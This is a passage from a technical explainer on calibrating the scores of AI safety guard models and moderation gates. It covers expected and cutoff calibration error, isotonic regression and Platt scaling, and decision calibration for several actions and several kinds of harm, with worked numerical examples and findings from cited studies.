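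Hu also estimated which general-purpose model would be cheapest to use, taking the cost per item as

(1 − π) · false-alarm rate + π · λ · miss rate,

where π is the share of items that are harmful and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. Across 15 combinations, with π from 1% to 50% and λ from 1 to 10, Qwen2.5-32B was cheapest in nine, OLMo in five and Gemma in one. OLMo won mainly when harm was rare, because it flags so little.

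In all five of those cases, however, using no gate would have given an even lower loss. At π = 1% and λ = 10, OLMo's loss is about 0.15 per item, compared with 0.10 for letting everything through. The comparison uses a threshold of 0.5 for every model, which is unsuitable when harm is so rare.

The study also uses only single-turn items in English, so it doesn't show how the results differ between languages. Most of the models are older open ones, although GPT-5.4-mini, which Hu added for reference, still missed 19% of harmful items. The ECEs don't carry over to ordinary traffic because the study's classes are balanced, whereas harm is rarer in ordinary traffic and the right score for the same evidence is lower.

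### Confident errors and repeated checks

Lek and colleagues found a similar mismatch in guard models. On the OpenAI Moderation benchmark, ShieldGemma 27B had the lowest ECE of 13 guards, 0.061, but the second-lowest F1, 51%. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items the guard catches. Llama Guard 3 had a slightly higher ECE, 0.071, but an F1 of 79%.

Averaging can also hide highly confident mistakes. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have nearly the same average ECE, 0.127 and 0.126, but their log losses are 1.69 and 0.50. Log loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the true label. A harmful request with a score of 0.4 adds 0.9 to the total, and one with a score of 0.001 adds 6.9. The difference suggests Llama Guard 4 makes far more extreme errors. Such errors matter most for severe harms, because a harmful request that scores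 0.001 gets through even at τ = 0.01.

A gate with a low ECE can still interrupt many harmless answers if it scores each answer repeatedly. ResponseGuard has an ECE of only 0.043, according to *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*. When it rescores an answer after each new sentence, with a threshold of τ = 0.5, it interrupts 28.5% of harmless answers. Each check gives a harmless answer another chance to cross the threshold, which an ECE calculated from one score per answer doesn't account for.

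### What an earlier audit found

Liu and colleagues had already audited nine guard models on 12 benchmarks in 2024. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on user prompts, at 0.144, and MD-Judge had the lowest on model responses, at 0.114. Several guards gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. On prompts that used jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 0.349, so a guard can classify requests well and still have unreliable confidence. Its ECE on responses to jailbreaks also varied with the model that wrote the response, from 0.092 for Qwen to 0.373 for Koala.

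A correction called contextual calibration measures how a guard labels an empty input and adjusts its scores to remove that bias. It lowered WildGuard's ECE to 0.002 on SimpleSafetyTests and 0.001 on the HarmBench prompts. Both sets contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that confidently labels everything harmful has an ECE near zero on them. On the OpenAI Moderation benchmark, which also contains harmless text, the same correction raised the ECE from 0.338 to 0.587.

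Temperature scaling helped much less in Liu and colleagues' study than it later did in Hu's. Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on one benchmark, XSTest, and applied it to all the others. Llama Guard 3's average expected calibration error on prompts stayed at 0.161, and MD-Judge's on responses rose from 0.114 to 0.145. Hu fitted and tested on different items from the same seven benchmarks, which is easier. Liu and colleagues advise against choosing a guard on calibration alone.

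Better calibration can still make a gate more useful. *UniGuard* (2026) compares two versions of a small guard, one trained with an extra penalty for miscalibrated confidence. Each version decided a case only if its confidence exceeded a threshold chosen on separate data, and otherwise deferred to a person or a stronger model. The version trained with the penalty decided about three quarters of the test cases, compared with only about two fifths for the other. The version without the penalty still had a high F1 on the cases it decided, because most were easy.

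## What must hold at a single threshold?

The least demanding condition on a gate's score is that, on each side of the threshold τ, the average score equals the fraction of requests that are harmful. Individual scores can be wrong as long as the errors cancel out on each side.

This is enough for the operator to predict the number of false alarms from the average score above τ and the number of misses from the average score below it.

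Real confidence scores can fail even this test. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) examines Laya, a model that gives a confidence with each decision. If an operator keeps only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, at most 10% of those answers should be wrong. With the published confidences, this threshold kept 34.0% of answers, and 16.0% of those were wrong. After recalibration, it kept 29.0%, and 5.8% of those were wrong.

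Matching averages do not guarantee that τ is the best threshold. Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so τ = 0.1, and the gate scores 10,000 requests as follows.

| Score | Requests | Harmful, according to the score | Actually harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,000 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.20 | 500 | 100 | 25 |
| 0.60 | 500 | 300 | 375 |

The gate flags 1,000 requests, and 400 of them are harmful, as the scores predict. The 600 false alarms add 600 to the loss and the 90 misses add 810, for a total of 1,410, also as predicted. But only 5% of the requests that score 0.20 are harmful, so the gate should let them through. Raising the threshold to 0.3 would avoid 475 false alarms and add 25 misses, reducing the loss to 1,160.

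### When another threshold would be better

The gain from moving a threshold depends only on the requests between the old threshold and the new one. On the scale where a false alarm costs τ and a miss costs 1 − τ, letting a request through instead of flagging it saves τ if the request is harmless and adds 1 − τ if it is harmful. With Y = 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, the saving is τ − Y in both cases. Moving from τ to a higher threshold τ′ therefore gains

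E[(τ − Y) · 1{τ ≤ p < τ′}],

where 1{…} equals 1 for requests with scores in that interval and 0 for all others. Every score in the interval is at least τ, so the gain is at most

E[(p − Y) · 1{τ ≤ p < τ′}],

which is the calibration error on the interval. In the example, the gain is 0.1 × 500 − 25 = 25 per 10,000 requests, or 250 in the original units, and the calibration error is 100 − 25 = 75 per 10,000. The same argument with the signs reversed covers a move to a lower threshold.

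If the average score is close to the true rate of harmful requests on every interval that begins or ends at τ, no other threshold can do much better. The operator needs less than this, though. Raising the threshold can't help if at least a fraction τ of the requests are harmful in every interval that starts at τ, and lowering it can't help if at most a fraction τ are harmful in every interval that ends at τ.

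### Cutoff calibration error

Costs can change, and different operators may use the same score with different thresholds. Rossellini and colleagues therefore consider all intervals at once. They define the cutoff calibration error as

max over intervals I of |E[(Y − p) · 1{p ∈ I}]|.

In the example, the cutoff error is 75/10,000 = 0.0075, whether computed from the requests that score 0.20 or from those that score 0.60. The two groups' errors cancel when combined. ECE, the average absolute gap between score and true rate, includes both errors and is 0.015. The cutoff error is never larger than the ECE.

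At any threshold τ, the gate's regret against every monotone rule is at most twice the cutoff error. A monotone rule flags either everything above some score or everything below some score. The proof also implies a tighter bound against other thresholds that flag high scores. Moving the threshold changes decisions only for scores in one interval, so the regret is at most the cutoff error. The factor of two is needed only for rules that flag low scores and let high ones through.

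Rossellini and colleagues leave out other rules because few people would use them. Their example is taking an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. If the true rate rises and falls as the score increases, they suggest using a better model.

Under this restriction, the cutoff error can be small even when the ECE is large. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives an example in which the true rate is alternately 0.2 above and 0.2 below the score in 50 narrow bands, each with 2% of the cases. The ECE is 0.2, but the cutoff error is 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, because errors in neighbouring bands cancel. At τ = 0.5, a rule that treated each band correctly would reduce the scaled loss by about 0.033, whereas no change of threshold could reduce it by more than 0.004. To get the larger reduction, the operator would have to alternate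 between flagging and allowing across more than 30 bands.

A small cutoff error, like a small ECE, can hide a large error in a small group. If the cutoff error is δ, the average gap inside an interval can be as large as δ divided by the share of requests in that interval. In the earlier example of a million requests, where the gate missed 500 harmful ones that correct scores would have stopped, the cutoff error is 0.00045, the same as the ECE.

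### Being close to a calibrated score

Another measure of miscalibration is the distance from calibration, which is the average absolute difference between the score and the nearest perfectly calibrated one. A closely related measure, the smooth calibration error, is the largest value of E[w(p)(Y − p)] over all weights w(p) that lie between −1 and 1 and change no faster than p does. An auditor can estimate both from labelled data, and tiny changes to the scores hardly affect them.

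Neither protects a gate, because a tiny change can move a score across the threshold. In the earlier example, three quarters of requests are harmful, and harmful requests score 0.75 − ε while harmless ones score 0.75 + ε. A constant score of 0.75 would be perfectly calibrated, so the distance from calibration is at most ε. But at τ = 0.75 the gate gets every request wrong, and its regret is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 3/8 however small ε is.

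The cutoff error does reveal this problem. With ε = 0.01, it is 0.75 × 0.26 = 0.195, so the bound on regret is 0.39, slightly above the actual 0.375. The bound for ordinary thresholds is also nearly exact, since flagging everything would reduce the loss by 0.1875 and the bound on that reduction is 0.195.

Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, show that adding random noise to the scores can partly fix the problem. If the distance from calibration is ε, suitable noise reduces the ECE to order √ε, and no method that adjusts each score separately can guarantee a better rate. In their example, the forecast chance of rain is 50.01% on dry days and 49.99% on wet ones, so someone who takes an umbrella when rain is more likely than not gets every day wrong. Noise much larger than the 0.02-percentage-point difference makes the two forecasts almost indistinguishable,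 so each noisy forecast near 50% is followed by rain about half the time. The decisions are then no worse than those based on a constant forecast, but the noise removes the information that could have distinguished wet days from dry ones.

### Why data cannot settle the ECE

ECE limits regret against every rule, monotone or not, but no method can estimate it reliably for every confidence score. Suppose scores are spread continuously between 0.4 and 0.6. In one case, a request with score v is harmful with probability v, so the ECE is zero. In another, the exact score determines the outcome, so that requests scoring 0.5137 might always be harmful and those scoring 0.5138 never. The scores that mark harmful requests are scattered so that they make up a fraction of about v of the scores near any value v, such as about half of those near 0.5. The ECE is then about 0.49.

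We could tell these worlds apart only if two requests had exactly the same score, which never happens with continuous scores. Any estimate must therefore be badly wrong in at least one of them. Chatterjee and Barber state a general version for the squared ECE, which averages the square of the gap. If the possible scores include an interval around 0.5, then for any estimator and any sample size, some distribution makes the estimator's average result wrong by at least 0.125.

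Calibration error measured by sorting scores into bins can depend on the choice of bins. Gopalan and Hu describe a score that is just below 0.5 for every harmless case and just above 0.5 for every harmful one. With an odd number of equal-width bins, all the scores fall into the middle bin and the measured error is zero. With an even number, a boundary at 0.5 separates the harmless cases from the harmful ones, and the measured error is almost 0.5.

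The second world is far-fetched, and ruling it out makes estimation possible. Chatterjee and Barber sort the cases by score, multiply each case's error Y − p by that of the next case, and average the products. Neighbouring cases have almost the same score, so if their true rates are also similar, the average product is close to the squared ECE. If the gap between score and true rate doesn't fluctuate too much, the bias of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of cases. In their tests on four models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, it was more accurate than the usual binned estimates. An operator who uses it has to assume that the gap doesn't fluctuate too much, and can't confirm this from the data.

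Rossellini and colleagues also prove a limit on recalibration procedures that use n labelled cases and guarantee a low ECE, with high probability, for any data source. If the outcomes are uncertain enough, the scores from such a procedure must usually take no more than about n² different values on most cases. Methods that give many cases the same score, such as histogram binning, can offer this guarantee, but methods that produce a smooth, strictly increasing curve, such as Platt scaling, can't.

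### Estimating the cutoff error

The cutoff error avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on the true rate at any one exact score. To estimate it, an auditor sorts the labelled cases by score and keeps a running total of Y − p, starting at zero and recording the total only after adding all cases with the same score. The estimated cutoff error is the difference between the highest and lowest totals, divided by n. In the example with 10,000 requests, the total goes from 0 to −75 and back to 0, so the estimate is 0.0075.

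Rossellini and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate differs from the true cutoff error by at most

(20 + √(2 log(1/δ))) / √n.

At 95% confidence, the numerator is about 22.4, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes about five million labelled cases. With fewer than about 500 cases, the bound is above 1 and gives no information about the error.

The bound's constants are loose. For a perfectly calibrated score, the running total is a random walk, and in a large sample the estimated cutoff error averages at most about 0.8/√n. With 10,000 cases that is 0.008, compared with a bound of 0.22. The error does shrink as 1/√n, however, so halving it takes four times as many cases. Rare harms require a much smaller error, because the cutoff error, like the ECE, is an average over all requests.

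The table compares the three measures, using the score of 0.74 for harmful requests and 0.76 for harmless ones.

| Measure | Value in this example | Can data estimate it for any score? | Which rules does it limit regret against? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from calibration | At most 0.01 | Yes | None |
| Cutoff calibration error | 0.195 | Yes | Monotone rules |
| ECE | 0.385 | No | All rules |

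Rossellini and colleagues also compared the measures in 100 simulations with τ = 0.35, fitting a logistic curve to data that increasingly departed from that shape. Low ECE and low cutoff error were associated with low regret, while distance from calibration was only weakly and noisily related to regret.

### Calibration decision loss

Hu and Wu measure regret directly. Their calibration decision loss is the most anyone could gain by recalibrating the score, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE.

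The range is wide because an error matters only where it changes a decision. Gopalan and Hu give examples close to both ends. If a score is always 0.5 but the true rate is 0.55, the ECE is 0.05 and the decision loss is 0.10, because every case has the same wrong score and the error can change every decision. If the scores are spread evenly and each is 0.05 too high, the ECE is still 0.05, but the decision loss is only about 0.0025. At any threshold, the error changes the decision for about one case in twenty, and the average loss from each change is small.

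Calibration decision loss can't be estimated in general either. Because it is at least the square of the ECE, a reliable estimate would distinguish the two worlds described above. Gopalan and colleagues show that the difficulty depends on which adjustments to the score the measure allows. Specifically, it depends on the VC dimension of that family of adjustments, which is the largest number of score values they can sort into "flag" and "allow" in every possible pattern.

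Increasing adjustments have a VC dimension of 1, since they can never flag a lower score while allowing a higher one. An auditor can therefore estimate the decision loss against them to within ε using log(1/ε)/ε² cases, up to a constant factor. If adjustments can flag up to r separate ranges of scores, the auditor needs about r times as many cases. If every adjustment is permitted, the VC dimension is infinite and no finite sample is enough.

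More surprisingly, the same is true of Lipschitz adjustments, whose output changes no faster than the score. Smooth weights make the smooth calibration error easy to estimate, but a smooth adjustment can still move slightly above and below a threshold, flagging and allowing closely spaced scores in any pattern. No finite number of cases is enough to reliably tell a perfectly calibrated score from one with a decision loss above 1/8 against such adjustments.

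Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, get around this by changing how people use the score. They first prove that if people use scores exactly as given, no measure can both limit regret against all rules and approach zero as the sample from a calibrated score grows. Each score in such a sample may occur only once, so a rule chosen with hindsight could match every outcome. Rounding prevents this by giving many cases the same score. If the operator randomly rounds each score up or down to a point on a grid, regret against all rules is at most four times their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss. Estimating this measure takes only slightly more data than estimating the cutoff error. Halving the estimation error takes about four times as many cases, compared with eight for a binned ECE that gives the same kind of protection.

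In their experiments, the cutoff error stopped tracking regret when the best adjustment was not monotone, while the new measure still tracked it. However, rounding is risky at the low thresholds that suit severe harms. On a grid of tenths, a score of 0.03 rounds to 0 with probability 0.7, so a gate with τ = 0.01 would usually let through a request it should stop. Such a gate needs either a grid much finer than 0.01 or a rule that compares the original score with τ and relies on the weaker guarantee from the cutoff error.

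### Isotonic regression and Platt scaling

Isotonic regression comes with a guarantee on the cutoff error. Because each merged group of cases gets its own rate of harm as its score, the errors in each group add up to zero on the cases used for fitting, and so does the error on every interval of the new scores. Only sampling error remains. Rossellini and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the cutoff error on new cases is at most

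(30 + 2√(2 log(2/δ))) / √n.

With a million cases and 95% confidence, this is 0.035, though these constants are probably loose too. The guarantee holds for any original score and any pattern of harm, as long as the labelled cases come from the same source as the new ones and were not used to train the original model.

Gopalan and colleagues add that, given enough data, isotonic regression does nearly as well as the best increasing adjustment of the scores for every weighting of errors at once. An operator who changes the weight on misses can therefore move τ without refitting the scores. For rules that flag several separate ranges, Gopalan and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for histogram binning when each bin holds about the same number of cases.

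Isotonic regression can still fail at low thresholds when labelled data are scarce. If the lowest-scoring group contains no harmful labelled cases, isotonic regression assigns it a score of exactly zero, and the gate lets those requests through at any positive τ. With 200 labelled cases in that group, the true rate of harmful cases could easily be above 0.01.

Recalibration can change a substantial share of decisions. *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models* (2026) studies gates that allow, flag or intervene in the output of image generators. In the setting with the largest effect shown, isotonic regression changed the action for up to about 17% of samples. Changes were most common at thresholds between about 0.45 and 0.60, because most samples were clearly on one side of very low or very high thresholds. Fewer changes at a low threshold can still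 matter more, because each miss there does more harm.

Platt scaling has no such guarantee, even with unlimited data, because the true rates may not follow its S-shaped curve. Suppose a classifier gives scores of 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88 equally often, and the true rates of harm are as follows.

| Original score | True rate | After isotonic regression | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
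| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Each method approaches these values as the number of labelled cases grows. Platt scaling gets the overall average right, but its curve must rise between the first two scores, where the true rate is flat. With τ = 0.05, the gate lets through the lowest third of requests, although 10% of them are harmful. With τ = 0.15, it flags the middle third, although their harm rate, also 10%, is below the threshold. The cutoff error is about 0.04, and more data would not reduce it.

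An operator who wants a smooth curve can still use Platt scaling if its cutoff error, estimated on separate labelled cases, is low enough after allowing for sampling error. If it isn't, the operator can switch to isotonic regression. Rossellini and colleagues also propose a modified Platt scaling that controls the cutoff error as the number of cases grows and needs no held-out cases.

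## What does decision calibration add when there are several actions and kinds of harm?

A gate that can allow, review or refuse has more than one threshold, and a system that screens for several kinds of harm gives a probability for each. Decision calibration covers both cases. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, define it for a stated set of cost functions. Take any cost function ℓ in the set, and any rule δ that would be optimal for some cost function in the set if the predictions were right. The predictions are decision-calibrated if, for every such pair,

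E[ℓ(δ(p), ỹ)] = E[ℓ(δ(p), y)],

where y is the real outcome and ỹ is an imaginary one drawn from the predicted probabilities p. The operator can compute the left side before seeing any outcomes. The right side is the real average cost.

When δ is the best rule for ℓ itself, this is the "no surprises" guarantee. Decision calibration also gives a limited form of "no regrets", in which no rule designed for another loss function in the set can do better than the rule designed for the operator's own. This holds because the operator's rule has the lowest predicted loss, and predicted losses equal real losses for all of these rules.

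Decision calibration only guarantees averages. If a gate allows 1,000 requests that each score 0.01, decision calibration can ensure that about ten of them are harmful, but the risk of a particular request could be zero or 50%. Zhao and colleagues warn that a hospital could not use the guarantee to promise any one patient a low expected loss. The guarantee also doesn't cover decision rules that use the input as well as the predictions.

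### Which operators does confidence calibration protect?

Zhao and colleagues prove that three older kinds of calibration are each equivalent to decision calibration for a particular set of costs.

| Calibration | What must match | Costs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Confidence in the top answer and its accuracy | Every wrong answer costs the same, and abstaining has a fixed price |
| Class-wise | Each class's probability and its frequency, one class at a time | False alarms and misses for one class can differ in cost, and abstaining has a fixed price |
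| Distribution | The whole list of probabilities and the frequencies of all classes | All |

Many published figures for guard models measure confidence calibration, but this is enough for few safety gates, because a miss and a false alarm are rarely equally harmful. In the first section's example, a guard called 100 requests harmful and 100 safe, all with confidence 0.9, and was right about 80 of the first group and all of the second. Its confidence was calibrated, since it was right 90% of the time overall, but its harm scores of 0.9 and 0.1 overstated the true rates of harm, which were 0.8 and 0.

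Suppose one operator assigns a loss of 1 to every error and 0.2 to a review. This operator accepts all the verdicts, expects 20 errors and gets 20. A second operator assigns a loss of 19 to a miss and 1 to a false alarm, so τ = 0.05 and the gate flags all 200 requests. This operator expects 100 false alarms but gets 120. Letting through the requests judged "safe" would have left only 20 false alarms, so the second operator's loss is six times as large as necessary.

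The opposite pattern is more dangerous. If all the "harmful" verdicts were right but only 80 of the 100 "safe" ones were, confidence would still be calibrated. A gate that let the "safe" requests through would then miss 20 harmful ones instead of the expected 10.

### Several actions and one kind of harm

When the outcome is either harmful or harmless, each action's expected loss is a straight line in p. Two different lines cross at most once, so each action can have the lowest expected loss on only one interval of scores. K actions therefore divide the range of scores into at most K intervals, as the cut points 0.02 and 0.8 divided it into three for the gate that allows, reviews or refuses.

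For one stated cost function, costs match the forecast if the average score equals the rate of harm in each interval. With two actions, this is the condition on each side of τ that opened the previous section. If the averages differ, the real cost exceeds the forecast by

Σₐ [ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0)] · E[(y − p) · 1{p ∈ Iₐ}],

where Iₐ is the interval on which the gate takes action a. Each expectation is at most the cutoff calibration error. In the three-action gate, the factor in square brackets is 100 for allowing, −10 for refusing and 0 for review, so a cutoff error of 0.001 can make the forecast wrong by at most 0.11 per request.

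With a single kind of harm, a low cutoff error already gives approximate decision calibration for any moderate number of actions. Decision calibration also implies a low cutoff error. If losses match the forecast for every possible pair of actions, the errors above every threshold must be small. The error on any interval must then be small too, because it is the difference between the errors above the interval's two ends.

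### Why act on the predictions as given?

Matching averages can justify using a gate's thresholds even though, as the previous section showed, those thresholds may be wrong. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) judge each rule by its worst result over all the true frequencies that a calibration guarantee allows. They prove that if the averages match in each of the K regions where the predictions favour a different action, no rule has a better worst result than acting on the predictions as given.

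Acting on the predictions leads to exactly the predicted loss, whatever the true frequencies are within those limits. The predictions could be exactly right, in which case no other rule has a lower loss.

In the previous section's example with τ = 0.1, raising the threshold to 0.3 reduced the loss by 250, because only 5% of the 500 requests scoring 0.20 were harmful. If 20% had been harmful, matching their score, the same change would have increased the loss by 500. An operator who knew only that the average score matched the harm rate on each side of τ could not tell whether raising the threshold would reduce or increase the loss.

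The result changes if the averages match only within bins whose edges do not line up with the thresholds. The best worst-case rule then treats every case in a bin as having the bin's average score. If the scores between 0 and 0.1 average 0.004, a gate using this rule with τ = 0.01 would let all those requests through, even one that scores 0.09, because matching averages within the bin do not guarantee that this request is riskier than the others. A safety gate therefore needs bin edges at its thresholds.

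Caution of this kind can lower average utility only slightly. In one experiment, a small neural network predicted bicycle rentals after being trained with a method that makes its errors uncorrelated with its predictions. A cautious rule that relied only on this guarantee had an average utility of 0.463 on ordinary test data, compared with 0.474 for a direct rule that acted on the predictions as given. When the outcomes were changed to hurt the direct rule as much as the guarantee allowed, the cautious rule scored 0.412 and the direct rule 0.393.

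### Several kinds of harm

With several kinds of harm, each request has a list of probabilities that add up to one. An action's expected cost is still a weighted sum of the probabilities, so the boundary between actions a and a′ is the linear equation

Σ_y p_y · [ℓ(a, y) − ℓ(a′, y)] = 0.

Suppose sending a request to a specialist has a loss of 1, and letting it through has a loss of 50 if it involves biological harm, 10 if it involves a cyberattack and 0 otherwise. The gate should send the request when 50 · p_bio + 10 · p_cyber ≥ 1. On a graph of the two probabilities, the boundary between the two actions is a straight line. The possible predictions over the three classes (biological harm, cyberattack and neither) form a triangle, which K actions divide into at most K convex pieces.

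Calibrating each class separately is not enough for these decisions. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) gives the example of an image classifier whose probabilities for "cat" and "dog" are each calibrated, although their sum is not a calibrated probability of "cat or dog". The same can happen with scores for different harms. In the table below, each group contains a third of all requests, and each cell shows the score followed by the true rate.

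| Group | Biological | Cyber | Fraud | Harmless | Biological or cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 → 0 | 0.1 → 0 | 0.3 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.2 → 0 |
| B | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.4 → 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.4 → 0.5 |

The scores are calibrated for all four classes. For example, only groups A and B have a biological score of 0.1, and their true rates of 0 and 0.2 average 0.1. But if an operator sends specialists every request with a combined biological and cyber score of at least 0.1, a third of the requests they review are from group A, which contains neither harm. At a combined threshold of 0.45, the gate would send them no requests, although half the requests in groups B and C involve one of the two harms.

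### How the recalibration algorithm works

Zhao and colleagues' algorithm corrects such errors for every cost function with K actions. It needs labelled cases and a tolerance ε, and it repeats three steps:

1. Search all the ways of dividing the predictions into K parts with linear boundaries. For each part, take the average error for every class, compute the length of that list of errors as a vector, and multiply it by the part's share of cases. The worst division is the one with the largest total.
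2. If the total is at most ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, shift all the predictions in each part by that part's average error, adjust them if necessary so that they remain valid probabilities, and start again.

For two actions, the worst division in the table separates group A from groups B and C, with a total of 0.163. The algorithm shifts group A to its true rates. It shifts groups B and C by their shared average error, adding 0.05 to each group's biological and cyber scores and subtracting 0.1 from its fraud score. These shifts make the combined biological and cyber score correct in all three groups.

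Group B still has a biological score of 0.15 when the true rate is 0.2, and group C has 0.35 when the true rate is 0.3. The worst remaining division separates these two groups and has a total of 0.047. The algorithm would stop here with ε = 0.05 but continue with a smaller tolerance. A division into two parts cannot separate three groups, so the next round would also move group A slightly away from its true rates, and later rounds would have to reduce the remaining errors.

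The process must end because each round reduces the average squared error by at least ε²/K, and that error cannot fall below zero. It therefore takes at most on the order of K/ε² rounds, or about 1,200 for three actions and ε = 0.05. Because each round reduces the error, the process also cannot replace good predictions with a useless constant.

### Why the data requirement stays manageable

An auditor who checks many divisions on the same sample will find some that look bad by chance. Linear boundaries limit this problem because they can separate a sample in far fewer ways than arbitrary boundaries can. Zhao and colleagues prove that with N labelled cases, C classes and K actions, the sampling error for all divisions at once is at most of order K^(3/2) · C/√N, ignoring logarithms. About K³C²/ε² cases, up to a constant factor, are therefore enough to keep the error below ε. Doubling the number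 of classes multiplies this number of cases by four, and doubling the number of actions multiplies it by eight.

Distribution calibration has to hold separately for each list of probabilities a system can predict. If the system rounds its probabilities to tenths, there are 11 possible predictions for two classes, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum prove that even distinguishing a perfectly calibrated predictor from one that is far from calibrated takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of classes.

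A single operator with K actions loses nothing by using decision calibration instead of the stronger distribution calibration. Zhao and colleagues show that this operator can replace each prediction with the average of all predictions that lead to the same action. The new predictions take at most K values, satisfy distribution calibration and lead to the same actions as before. In the example with τ = 0.1, the score of 0.01 would stay the same, while 0.20 and 0.60 would both become 0.40. These values match the true rates on the two sides of the threshold. But an operator who weighs errors differently could no longer separate requests that had scored 0.20 from those that had scored 0.60.

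Computation is a bigger obstacle than the amount of data needed. Gopalan and colleagues prove that finding the worst division is as hard as finding the linear boundary that makes the fewest mistakes on noisy labels, which probably takes more than polynomial time as the number of classes grows. In practice, Zhao and colleagues replace the sharp boundaries with smooth ones and search by gradient descent. This search can miss the worst division, so a search that finds no violation does not prove there is none.

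An operator who knows the cost function does not need the search, because the regions are then fixed and checking them takes one average per action. If there are several known cost functions, the operator checks the regions for each one. The search is necessary only if the guarantee has to cover cost functions that nobody has specified.

Gopalan and colleagues also propose a condition that an auditor can check in polynomial time for any fixed tolerance. For every set of labels, such as "biological or cyber", the combined probability must be close to a calibrated one. However, a probability that is close to calibrated can still be unreliable at a gate's threshold, as the example of scores just above and below 0.75 showed.

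### The 2021 experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested their algorithm on image classifiers. One classified photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnoses with about 90% accuracy, and a hypothetical hospital used its probabilities to decide whether to treat. The loss was high for leaving a malignant lesion untreated and moderate for treating a benign one. Before recalibration, the actual loss was usually much higher than the predicted loss, but afterwards the two almost matched.

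Another experiment used 500 random loss functions, with three actions each. About five rounds of recalibration were enough to reduce both the average and the largest gap between predicted and actual loss. The gaps were smaller than after Dirichlet calibration, an older method that fits one formula to the whole list of probabilities. Accuracy rose by 0.40% and squared error fell by 0.010. The actual loss from decisions fell only slightly, so the main benefit was a better forecast of that loss.

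The ImageNet experiment used photographs in 1,000 categories, with 40,000 images for recalibration and 10,000 for testing. The algorithm still narrowed the gap with all 1,000 categories, although it needed more rounds and fitted the recalibration images more closely than the test images. Accuracy rose by 0.30% on average. Dirichlet calibration worked with ten categories but did much worse with 1,000.

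These results are weak evidence about safety gates. The random losses came from a normal distribution, so one mistake was rarely 99 times as bad as another, and an average over 500 such loss functions is a poor guide to how a gate performs when its threshold is close to zero.

### Checking the forecast for one decision

An operator can also reduce the list of probabilities to one number, the predicted utility of acting on it. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) defines a utility calibration error for this number. It is the cutoff calibration error with actual utility in place of outcomes and predicted utility in place of scores. This measure remains practical with many classes.

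A low error limits regret when the operator compares the predicted utility with a threshold, for example to decide whether to use the system on a case. No increasing or decreasing adjustment of the predicted utility can then reduce the loss by more than twice the error. But the error measures only the forecast's accuracy, not whether the gate chose a good action. If each review incurs a fixed loss, a gate that sends harmless requests to review has a perfectly accurate forecast and still wastes the reviewers' time.

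Errors about different kinds of harm can also cancel out in the expected loss. Suppose a system predicts that 10% of a group of requests are harmful and that half of those are severe. Allowing a severe one carries a loss of 100, and allowing a mild one carries a loss of 20. The predicted average loss from allowing a request is 0.1 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 6. If 20% are actually harmful but only an eighth of those are severe, the actual average loss is also 0.2 × (0.125 × 100 + 0.875 × 20) = 6.

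The forecast cost is correct even though the system predicts half the true rate of harm and four times the true share of severe harms. If the operator later sets the cost of a mild harm at 40, the forecast rises to 7 and the actual cost to 9.5.

*Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (Futami, Huang and Takeuchi, 2026) shows how to find such errors when the labels form a tree, with "harmful" or "harmless" at the top and subtypes below. The paper proves that the gap between real and predicted utility is the sum of one contribution from each branching point. In the example, the top branch adds 6 to the loss and the branch between severe and mild subtracts 6, so the two cancel. The paper's measure checks each contribution before adding them up, and its recalibration method changes only the branches that fail. Standard decision calibration would also detect this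 error, because it compares the average probability of every class with its frequency.

### When costs are not proportional to the outcome

With a fixed list of classes, expected harm is always a weighted sum of the class probabilities. That calculation doesn't work if the system predicts an amount, such as the money a fraud would steal, and the harm is not proportional to it. For example, a certain loss of $10 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000 have the same average loss. If harm is the square of the amount lost, the expected harm is 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. A system that predicts only the average amount cannot distinguish them.

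The system can solve this by also predicting the average of the squared amount. Other loss functions require predictions of other features of the outcome, sometimes very many. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* that if operators always choose the action with the lowest predicted loss, checking decision calibration with m features takes at least on the order of √m labelled cases.

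The proof compares two situations with m equally likely predictions. In one, the outcome is randomly above or below the prediction each time, so the predictions are calibrated. In the other, each prediction is wrong in the same direction every time it appears. An auditor can tell these apart only by seeing the same prediction twice, and a repeat becomes likely only after about √m cases.

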